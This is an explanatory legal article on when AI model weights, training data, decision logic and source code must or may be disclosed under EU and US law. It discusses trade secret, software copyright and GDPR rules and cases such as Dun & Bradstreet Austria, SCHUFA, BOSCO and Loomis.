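# Disclosing AI model weights, training data and decision logic when laws conflict

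## What can be disclosed, who asks for it, and which laws apply

Disclosure of an AI system means handing over information about how a developer built it and how it reaches its results. Laws in the European Union and the United States now require much of this information to be disclosed. A lender that refuses credit automatically may have to explain the refusal, a developer may have to publish a summary of its model's training material, and a regulator can demand internal documents and data. Much of the same information falls under laws that restrict disclosure: trade secret law, copyright in computer programs, and data protection law, which governs the use of information about identifiable people. Developers often cite one of these laws when they refuse a request. The law they cite sometimes forbids the disclosure and sometimes only allows them to refuse.

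### Four kinds of material

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody can read them like a specification. Evaluators have to run the model and observe it, so what they can find depends heavily on the kind of access they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where they can also inspect the weights and internal states and retrain the model on new examples. Grey-box access, between the two, shows some internals, such as the probability the model gives each candidate for the next word. Black-box testing can miss a dangerous ability, and Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes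 such misses rarer. But weights contain no readable record of where the training data came from, and they don't include the filters and usage limits that a company adds to its product.

Training data is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from. A checker can use it to establish whether a particular medical record or laboratory protocol was included, and whether a good test score reflects skill or only exposure to the test questions. The checker cannot tell from it how the finished model behaves, because later training can change that considerably. Training data is also the central evidence for copyright holders. Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) that they cannot prove infringement or negotiate a licence without knowing whether a developer used their work, and that most developers do not disclose their data sets.

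Decision logic is the set of factors, procedures and principles a system uses to reach a result about a person. For a refused loan application, it might include the applicant's income and repayment history, the effect a higher income would have had, and whether an employee reviewed the score. The applicant can use this information to spot a wrong figure and contest the refusal. It is much less useful to someone checking the whole system, because an explanation of one refusal doesn't show how often the system makes errors about other applicants.

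Source code is a program in the form people write and read. In a conventional scoring program, the code contains the rules, so reading it may be enough to explain a result. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that American courts too often denied defendants the source code of software that had produced the evidence against them. A large language model's code reveals less because the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, but the code can still show how the company cleaned its data or when a safety filter runs.

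### Five recipients

An affected person is someone about whom a system has produced a result. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data protection and AI, describes two rights such a person may have. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives access to "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision. The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, gives a narrower right to learn what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Neither right requires disclosing code or weights, which would not help an average reader.

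The public receives whatever a developer must publish, and publication can't be undone. A court receives evidence from the parties to a case and can issue a protective order limiting who may see that evidence and how they may use it. A regulator can demand more information than most other recipients can. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a data protection authority can order a company to supply any information the authority needs for its tasks, and the authority's staff owe a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave.

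An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a model, usually by agreement with the developer and under a confidentiality contract. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (the AI Act's term for models able to do many different tasks) calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. There is a fairly strong case for giving evaluators access to more than public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that some dangerous systems may run only inside the company that built them, so tests of public products would miss them.

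### Laws that compel disclosure

The AI Act mainly creates duties to disclose. A provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content and give companies that build on the model information including its architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and provenance of its training data. The Act also gives authorities inspection powers, which in certain cases include access to source code. Its details are still changing. In June, the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that it had approved amendments that simplify the law but keep its main provisions. In the United States, a 2024 California law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data.

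The GDPR requires a company to tell people how it uses their data and to answer regulators, but it also restricts what the company may do with that data, including passing it on. Trade secret law and software copyright contain no comparable duty to disclose.

### The test for a trade secret

The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Information counts as a trade secret only if it meets all of these requirements:

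1. It is secret, in that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Weights usually qualify as trade secrets when a company keeps them on guarded servers, but not once it has posted them for anyone to download. Training data is a harder case because each scraped web page is public, but a developer's selection and mixture of sources can still be secret. The Directive applies the secrecy requirement to information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". Telling one publisher that its site is in the set therefore reveals far less than releasing the full list.

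Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive makes disclosing a trade secret lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) leaves in force any rule that requires a company, for reasons of public interest, to reveal trade secrets to the public or to administrative or judicial authorities. Recital 18 (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the head of the directive) preserves any duty of confidentiality that binds the recipient. So a developer that gives a regulator a trade secret under a legal duty acts lawfully, and the regulator is still bound by any duty to keep it confidential.

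### What software copyright covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), the Software Directive, governs copyright in computer programs. It protects a program's expression, meaning the code as written, and its preparatory design material. It does not protect the underlying ideas and principles, and under recital 11 this exclusion covers logic and algorithms to the extent that they consist of ideas and principles. A company can therefore describe in its own words how a licensed program ranks applicants without infringing the program's copyright.

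Reproducing a program in whole or in part, translating it, or distributing it to the public requires the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. One exception, in the Software Directive, lets anyone with the right to use a copy observe, study and test how the program functions while running it in the ways they are entitled to. A contract cannot remove this right, but the exception does not entitle them to the source code.

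### What makes data personal

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ..." (quoted in *What is personal data?*, Data Protection Commission, Ireland). The information need not include a name. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the company or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key separately, is less straightforward.

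*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns an EU body that sent pseudonymised comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every holder, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. It also held that the duty to inform people depends on the position of the body that collected the data, at the time of collection, so the EU body had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the same reasoning matters to a developer that strips names from a data set before an evaluator sees it.

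The definition seems likely to survive the current reforms. In October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to data and privacy law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the Parliament. There is a separate dispute over whether weights contain personal data or copies of the works a model learned from.

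Passing personal data to anyone requires a legal basis. A legal obligation qualifies only if it comes from EU or member state law. Even then, under recital 31 of the GDPR, authorities should make their requests in writing, give reasons, ask only occasionally, and not request an entire filing system.

### True conflict and permission to withhold

Laws truly conflict when one requires a disclosure that another forbids. If a law only permits the developer to withhold information, and none forbids disclosure, the developer can choose to disclose it. Someone whose request is refused can then challenge the refusal or persuade the developer to disclose. Resolving a true conflict requires a court or legislator to decide which law takes priority, or a form of disclosure that satisfies both.

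Whether a law restricts disclosure by a developer depends partly on whose interest the law protects. The Trade Secrets Directive prohibits disclosure without the consent of the secret's holder, so a developer can reveal its own secret without breaking trade secret law. A developer that says trade secret law forbids it to do so is therefore wrong, though it may still have a right to refuse under the law that requires disclosure. The standard example is Recital 63 of the GDPR (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), which says that a person's access to data should not harm trade secrets or software copyright, but that the company may not use this to refuse all information.

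A developer cannot waive rights that belong to someone else, such as its customers' data protection rights or a software supplier's copyright and trade secrets. Most true conflicts will involve these rights, and they are most likely when the demand comes from abroad. Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive covers disclosures under "Union or national law", and a legal obligation under the GDPR must also come from EU or member state law. On that wording, an American court order does not by itself meet either requirement.

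### Questions to ask of a request

Five questions, in this order, sort out most requests:

1. What material does the requester want, and for what purpose?
2. Who is asking, and what duty of secrecy will bind them?
3. Which law, if any, compels the disclosure?
4. Does another law forbid it, or only permit a refusal?
5. Would a narrower form of disclosure serve the purpose?

A hypothetical Dublin company trains a customer-service model on a single data set containing two million news articles scraped from the web, 40,000 records of its own customers, and a code library licensed from a software house under a confidentiality clause. A customer complains that the model revealed her address to a stranger, and the data protection authority demands the whole data set.

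The authority wants the training data to trace how an address reached the model's answers. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy. The GDPR requires the company to give the authority what it needs for its tasks, which clearly includes some customer records. The code library has no obvious connection to a leaked address.

Whether another law forbids the handover depends on the part of the set. The selection of articles may be a trade secret, but it belongs to the company, so trade secret law does not stop the company from disclosing it. The publishers hold copyright in the articles under general copyright law, but the company could avoid copying them by providing a list of web addresses. For the customer records, the authority's order supplies the legal basis, and the company's reasonable objection is to the quantity. The code is harder because the software house keeps its copyright,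 even though Article 3(2) removes its trade secret claim as far as the order requires disclosure. The Software Directive lists no exception for copies that a licensee makes for a regulator. Unless the licence or national law permits such copies, a demand for a copy of the library could produce a true conflict.

A narrower disclosure avoids it. The authority can leave out the code, and the company can search the set for the complainant's details while an official watches.

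A newspaper publisher might instead write to ask whether its articles are in the training set. If the model is a general-purpose one, the public summary required by the AI Act may give a partial answer. Writing a letter doesn't entitle the publisher to the data set, and the company may decline to say more, or it could tell the publisher only whether its site is included. If the publisher sues, the disclosure would go to a court, which can order the company to produce evidence and restrict who sees it.

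Finally, an outside evaluator, hired by the company to test whether the model can write malicious software, asks for everything. No law compels the company to agree. It can consent to the release of its own secrets but not the software house's, and Article 3(2) no longer covers those unless another law allows their disclosure. Sharing the customer records also needs a different legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that the customers' own interests do not override. If the company removes names, the GDPR might not apply to the records once the evaluator holds them, but the company would still have to tell its customers about the transfer. The law therefore restricts disclosure to the evaluator more than it restricted disclosure to the regulator, even though the evaluator has the better reason to read the code. Charnock and colleagues suggest that controlled interfaces could let evaluators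 work with training data without exposing it, but they expect that the privacy-preserving tools for this must first become more efficient at large-scale computation.

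## Explaining an automated decision without handing over the algorithm

When a computer rejects someone's loan or contract application, that person can ask the company for an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information" about the decision's logic, and the company normally has a month to answer. This right supports Article 22, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such a decision is lawful, for example because a contract requires it or the person has agreed to it, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

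### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, CK, for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

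CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from giving CK more than she already had, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. It found that CK could not tell from this information how the company had forecast her behaviour, and that the company had not properly explained why it could not tell her more.

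The information did not match the outcome either, because CK's score indicated very good credit standing but the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further after losing the case, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information the company still had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information it gave her. In February 2022 the court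 asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A general leaflet about credit scoring is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the system does not exempt the company from the duty to explain.

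Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because these are not concise and intelligible explanations. A requester therefore cannot insist on the formula as the explanation. The Court cited official guidelines under which the company does "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm, so it did not rule out wider disclosure in a particular case. Someone who wants the program itself will usually need to rely on another law, such as the public access rules behind Spain's BOSCO judgment.

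The Court set this standard because people cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. A judge assessing a company's explanation can therefore ask whether this applicant could tell from it what the company got wrong. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

CK could demand the profile itself too, but under a different part of the GDPR. The opening words of Article 15(1) give people access to their personal data, including data that a company has generated about them, so that they can check whether it is correct. A request that cites only Article 15(1)(h) may miss this. A better one cites Article 15(1) as a whole, goes to both the company that refused the application and the agency that supplied the score, and asks for:

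- the score, the personal data behind it and the source of that data;
- the effect of each item on the score, starting with the most important;
- the part the score played in the refusal;
- the changes to the data that would have produced a different result.

### Showing the effect of changed inputs

The last item comes from the judgment, in which the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

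An invented lender shows how this works. It starts every applicant at 50 points and adds one point for each €200 of monthly income above €1,000. It subtracts eight points for each late payment in the past year, and another eight if the applicant lives in a district with many unpaid debts. Anyone who reaches the cut-off of 38 gets the loan. Ana earns €2,000, has two late payments and lives in one of these districts, so her score is 50 + 5 − 16 − 8 = 31. The lender changes two inputs, one at a time:

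| Application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 31 | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | 39 | Accepted |
| Income of €2,800 instead of €2,000 | 35 | Refused |

The lender can tell Ana that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, or with an income of at least €3,400. If the bank recorded one of the late payments by mistake, she now knows what to contest without seeing the formula.

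If the lender's answer includes the scores, Ana can work out that a late payment lowers the score by eight points, and a few applicants comparing letters could reconstruct most of the rule. An answer that states only which changes would have reversed the refusal reveals much less, and Ana can still contest the late payment.

The method's weakness is that the lender chooses which changes to show. Neither of its examples mentions Ana's address, although the same application from another district would have scored 39 and succeeded. Changed inputs alone are therefore a poor explanation. Ana also needs the full list of data the lender used, which she should get under the Court's main requirement. She should then check whether the examples leave out anything on that list.

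A company can use this method even if it doesn't understand its own model. It can change one entry in the application, resubmit it and record the result, which works for a neural network with billions of weights as well as for a points table. A large language model may give different answers to the same application, so the company would have to repeat the test before attributing a different result to the altered entry. Prompting the model for an explanation is riskier, since the reasons it generates may not be the ones that produced the result, and the GDPR requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

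### When the company claims secrecy

Under Recital 63, trade secrets do not justify refusing all information, and the Court of Justice of the European Union added a procedure to this rule. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice adapted this procedure from its earlier case law on evidence, under which a national court may inspect third parties' personal data before deciding whether to pass all or part of it to the other side.

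Ana's lender, for example, might claim that its deduction for certain districts is a trade secret. It would then have to show the authority the whole rule. The authority could decide that Ana needs to know that her address lowered her score and that another address would have changed the result. It could also decide that she can contest the decision without knowing how many points she lost or seeing the debt statistics behind the deduction.

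Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced in each case and a member state cannot fix the result beforehand. National law can still restrict access where the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

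The judgment leaves unclear whether a company must send the material to the authority as soon as it refuses a request, or only once the person complains. Someone who is refused on grounds of secrecy should therefore probably complain rather than wait.

### What happened in Vienna and elsewhere

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). No later decision by the Vienna court in CK's case appears to be public, so it is unclear what she eventually received.

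Other Austrian cases moved faster. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. The authority warned that a generic description of scoring would probably not be enough, that it would apply the ruling immediately, and that it could fine companies that did not comply.

On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided a 2018 complaint against a credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had denied making automated decisions or holding specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores about him to other companies in 2016 and 2018. Its secrecy claim failed because it neither identified nor submitted the secret information, despite the court's repeated requests.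 The court therefore never had to weigh a real secret against the complainant's interest.

In September the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) dealt with the case of a man whose agent had applied for an energy contract on his behalf. Within a minute the supplier sent a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The man reported that the credit agency KSV1870 had given him a score of 403. A letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone at 400 or above, so a small correction to his data might have reversed the refusal.

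KSV1870 had sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority pointed out that no other effect is conceivable, so this explained nothing. It gave KSV1870 four weeks to identify the specific data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and to explain how each input influenced it and what the score could mean for a contract. The supplier also had to provide an explanation. The authority accepted that the supplier could lawfully automate its decisions because it received at least 6,000 applications a month, but the supplier still had to explain them. Both companies could appeal.

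A German court was more specific about what may stay secret. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case involving Germany's main credit bureau. A man with no record of missed payments applied for a €5,000 loan, and SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a risk between "significantly increased" and "high". In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on his score and explain why they predict repayment and how changes to his data would alter the result. SCHUFA could keep its formula and its comparison groups secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

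SCHUFA had by then announced a simpler score with published point values, which weakened its case for secrecy. According to PwC Legal, the new score uses 12 factors, while the old system used more than 250. A company that finds its score too hard to explain can replace it with a simpler one.

### How earlier courts handled secret scores

American courts have approached the problem through the constitutional right to due process. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis could check the answers that went into the program but not how it weighed them, and the court let the developer keep that method secret. The court ruled that the score must not determine the sentence and required that sentencing judges receive a written warning about the secrecy and the score's other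 weaknesses.

Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district rated them with a vendor's secret formula and could dismiss them for low ratings. A federal court let their due process claim proceed because they had no way to verify the ratings. The court did not order the vendor to reveal the formula, since the district could protect the teachers by no longer relying on it. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. This remedy avoids the conflict with trade secret law, but courts have made little use of it in the GDPR cases.

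The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closest to the later EU standard. In April 2023 it ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain several automated decisions about drivers, including Uber's closure of accounts for suspected fraud. It did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the closures, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and still treated the closures as automated decisions.

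### Which decisions the right covers

That finding matters because Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as the decision itself if the lender's action depends heavily on it. This largely prevents the agency from arguing that it only supplies a number and the lender decides. The one-minute refusal in the KSV1870 case was strong evidence of such dependence.

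The applicant still needs to identify an actual decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic. A lower court rejected the agency's challenge to that order because a poor score could lead to automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because the lower court had found only that such a decision was possible, without establishing that one had been made about the man. This is a strict reading, since Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least in those cases", which might suggest that other cases can qualify.

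German courts have disagreed on what a person must prove to challenge the scoring itself. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score had decided the matter unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and that a court in Leipzig accepted an abstract risk as sufficient. A Munich appeal court instead required the claimant to show a decision that rested decisively on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). An applicant should therefore keep the refusal and any record of how quickly it arrived.

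### What one explanation leaves out

A complete and accurate explanation can still hide a fault in the system. Suppose that, among people who would have repaid, Ana's lender refuses 200 in every 1,000 from her district and 100 in every 1,000 from elsewhere. Each of the 200 could receive a correct explanation without learning about the difference. To find it, a checker needs many people's applications and scores, and has to estimate whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Applicants can pool their letters, but people who ask for explanations are unlikely to be typical of all applicants.

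The expert in CK's case had asked for a year of other people's scores, which would have helped CK check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. But those scores are other people's personal data, so under the Court's procedure the company must give them to the authority or court, which decides whether CK can see them. CK therefore has a right to an explanation but may have to rely on an official to check that it is true.

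General statistics are also hard to obtain. In a second ruling of June 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court held that a person's credit score is personal data but the economic statistics used to calculate it are not, so the general right of access does not cover them (PPC Land, *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*). The court left open whether a company might have to disclose them under Article 15(1)(h) as part of the logic behind an automated decision.

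### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act fills one of these gaps. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes most credit scoring of individuals, and uses in recruitment and access to public benefits. If a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence and refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) but could have one under Article 86. The organisation that uses the system must explain the decision, though it may know little about how the developer built the system.

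The new right in Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it reveals no more about how a system treats a whole population. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for these systems to December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on a system's high-risk status, applicants probably cannot count on it before then.

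## Obtaining or studying source code that copyright protects

The GDPR gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation, but not normally to the program that made the decision. In Spain, Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, requested one such program, BOSCO, under the law on access to public information. BOSCO decides who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against official records. The company then sees a green or red flag, which it has to follow even though BOSCO gives no reasons for a red one.

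In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the program's technical specification, test results and source code then in use. Civio wanted to check whether BOSCO followed the legal rules on eligibility. It later told the courts that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that no rule required.

### Seven years of refusals

The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal, so Civio complained to the national transparency council. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, and that releasing it would let others copy a program the state owned and would endanger security and personal data. In February 2019 the council rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it, but accepted the copyright argument and ordered the release of everything except the code.

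Civio received two documents, which it made public in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. One describes what BOSCO does and how. The other lists the situations an applicant might be in and how the program responds to each.

Civio went to court for the code and lost twice. The first court held in 2021 that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. It also accepted new evidence from the official who ran the ministry's computer systems. He warned that attackers could search the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more serious. The appeal court agreed in April 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) pointed out that the ruling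 also endorsed a warning that attackers might use the ministry's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

### How Spain's Supreme Court weighed the objections

The Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (11 September 2025) reversed both lower-court rulings and ordered the state to give Civio the code. Spain's transparency law lists copyright and public security among the possible limits on access, but a public body can rely on them only if the refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The lower courts had not weighed the competing interests.

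The court agreed with the government that BOSCO is a protected computer program. Civio had argued that the code was in effect an official legal text, which Spanish copyright law does not protect, but it conceded the point at the hearing. Copyright lets authors recover their investment and rewards them for their work. In assessing the harm from disclosure, the court found this purpose much weaker here because the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public task and was not competing in a market. It held that the mere risk of somebody exploiting the code without permission could not outweigh the public interest in checking it. The state could reduce that risk by forbidding Civio to publish the code or use it for other purposes, or by requiring a signed confidentiality undertaking.

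The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure creates a security risk, but it rejected their conclusion that the risk justified refusal. The government's own evidence showed that every program carries this risk, so if the risk were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code under the transparency law. The court also noted that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. It rejected the data protection objection because BOSCO's code contains no applicant's data, although it counted the danger of a later break-in as part of the security risk.

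The government could still have won with better evidence. The court found that the security risks were not specified well enough, which suggests that a public body would have a stronger case if it identified a particular weakness and explained why it could not fix it before disclosure. Civio's case was also stronger because BOSCO decided claims to a social right, gave no reasons, could repeat a single error across thousands of applications and was not supervised by an independent authority. The court concluded that a description of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether BOSCO followed the rules.

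### Did Civio need the code?

The last conclusion has attracted the sharpest criticism. In *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, Tahirí Moreno (2025) argues that the code was unnecessary because the fixed eligibility rules leave no room for judgement. If BOSCO rejects an applicant who meets every condition, it has made a mistake. He thinks the lack of reasons and human review were more serious faults, and that access to code cannot make up for either. Spain's data protection authority had already sanctioned the ministry, partly for not guaranteeing applicants human intervention.

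This argument is good for a single applicant, who needs reasons and a correction far more than code. It is less convincing for the system as a whole, because many refused applicants will not know the rules well enough to spot a mistake, and a rare combination of circumstances may never produce a complaint. Someone reading the code can look for errors that nobody has reported. But Civio had identified the problems with widows and large families without the code, so documents and test cases can reveal a good deal.

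Critics also disagree about how far the judgment extends. Tahirí Moreno considers state ownership of the code one of the main reasons, perhaps the main one, why access prevailed over copyright. A private supplier could more plausibly show commercial loss, and an agency that released its code would be disclosing someone else's property. He still thinks the court's proposed safeguards could support restricted access to privately owned code. *Transparencia algorítmica y derechos de propiedad intelectual*, a comparison of five cases by Azuaje Pirela and Ordelin Font (2026), similarly argues that intellectual property should not automatically block access, and that refusing access in the public sector should require real, proven harm. The five cases include Loomis, in which a private company owned the secret method.

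Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, writes in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that source code is neither the only nor the best route to transparency, because most citizens cannot understand it and a duty to publish it could deter qualified suppliers. He suggests that independent experts could check a system instead, and that Spain's new AI supervisory agency could do this for public bodies. If the agency does, a later court might give less weight to the lack of supervision that helped Civio's case.

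Civio won its case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it listed enforcement of the judgment as an aim for 2026. Such delays are not unusual in Spain, where Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that public bodies had failed to follow between 2015 and March 2025. A requester in this position should ask for a deadline and for the version in use, since an outdated copy could lack the error they are looking for. When the code arrives, they can run it on the published test cases and compare its results with the live system's to check that the versions match.

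### Studying a program without the owner's permission

The transparency law helped Civio because a public body held the code. Someone with a working copy of a private company's program may be able to study it without asking permission. Companies usually distribute programs as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. The EU's Software Directive treats testing such a program very differently from decompiling it (translating the machine code into something like source code).

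Testing falls under Article 5(3), which lets lawful users of a program study how it works in order to discover its underlying ideas and principles. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), a company bought licences for a statistics program and studied its behaviour to write a competing one. The company did not see the source code or decompile the program. The Court of Justice held that the copyright owner could not use the licence to prevent this study, even if its purpose went beyond what the licence allowed.

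A hospital that runs a licensed triage program on its own computers could therefore submit thousands of invented patients, change only their ages, and record how the urgency scores move. Copyright law does not require the developer's consent for this. The same right does little for someone testing a chatbot over the internet, because they have no copy of the program. But sending the chatbot questions doesn't copy the program, so copyright rarely prevents this testing, though the service's contract terms may.

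Article 6 permits decompilation only to get information that a person needs to make an independently created program work with other programs, and only if that information is not already readily available. They may decompile only the parts they need. They cannot use what they learn for other goals, or pass it on unless interoperability requires it. The hospital could decompile the part of the triage program that exchanges data with its patient records, but it could not rely on Article 6 to look for age bias or publish what it found. As with testing, a contract cannot remove this right.

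In *Top System v Belgian State* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions in Article 6. The purchaser may do only what the correction requires and must follow any contract terms on how to make it, but the contract cannot prohibit correction altogether. A triage program clearly has an error if it ignores a patient's age when its specification requires it to take age into account. If the program works as designed but the design is unfair, the hospital has a much weaker case for decompiling it on this ground.

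Trade secret law restricts this kind of study less than copyright does. Article 3(1)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive allows people to acquire a secret by observing, testing or taking apart a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty prevents them from acquiring the secret. Decompiling a program can therefore comply with trade secret law and still infringe copyright.

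In the United States, reverse engineering can be lawful under fair use, a general defence to copyright infringement. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected functional elements and the person has a legitimate reason for doing so. Contracts can restrict reverse engineering more than in the EU, and in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) another appeals court enforced a licence term that prohibited it.

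### Section 1201 and AI research in the United States

A researcher with a good fair use defence to copyright infringement can still violate section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption around a program. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and a deliberate violation for profit can be a crime. The section has permanent exceptions for some security testing, encryption research and work on interoperability.

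Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the prohibition is harming, or is likely to harm, lawful uses of a class of works. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers sought an exemption for studying generative AI models. The original request concerned bias, and supporters broadened it to other aspects of a model's trustworthiness, including harmful outputs.

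The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not causing the problems researchers had described. The researchers were studying models on company servers, where the company could suspend their accounts or limit the number of questions they asked, even with an exemption. The Register suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to help.

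The reasoning is sound for hosted chatbots but less so for models on a user's own device. Suppose a phone contains an encrypted language model that summarises messages. An existing exemption lets researchers bypass protection on a lawfully acquired device for good-faith security research, so they could look for a flaw that lets an attacker read the messages. The exemption does not clearly cover testing whether the summaries are less accurate for some dialects, because lower accuracy isn't a security flaw in the ordinary sense. Researchers might argue that section 1201 does not protect the weights, since it is unsettled whether American copyright covers numbers produced by training. But the same encryption may also protect ordinary program code, which copyright does cover.

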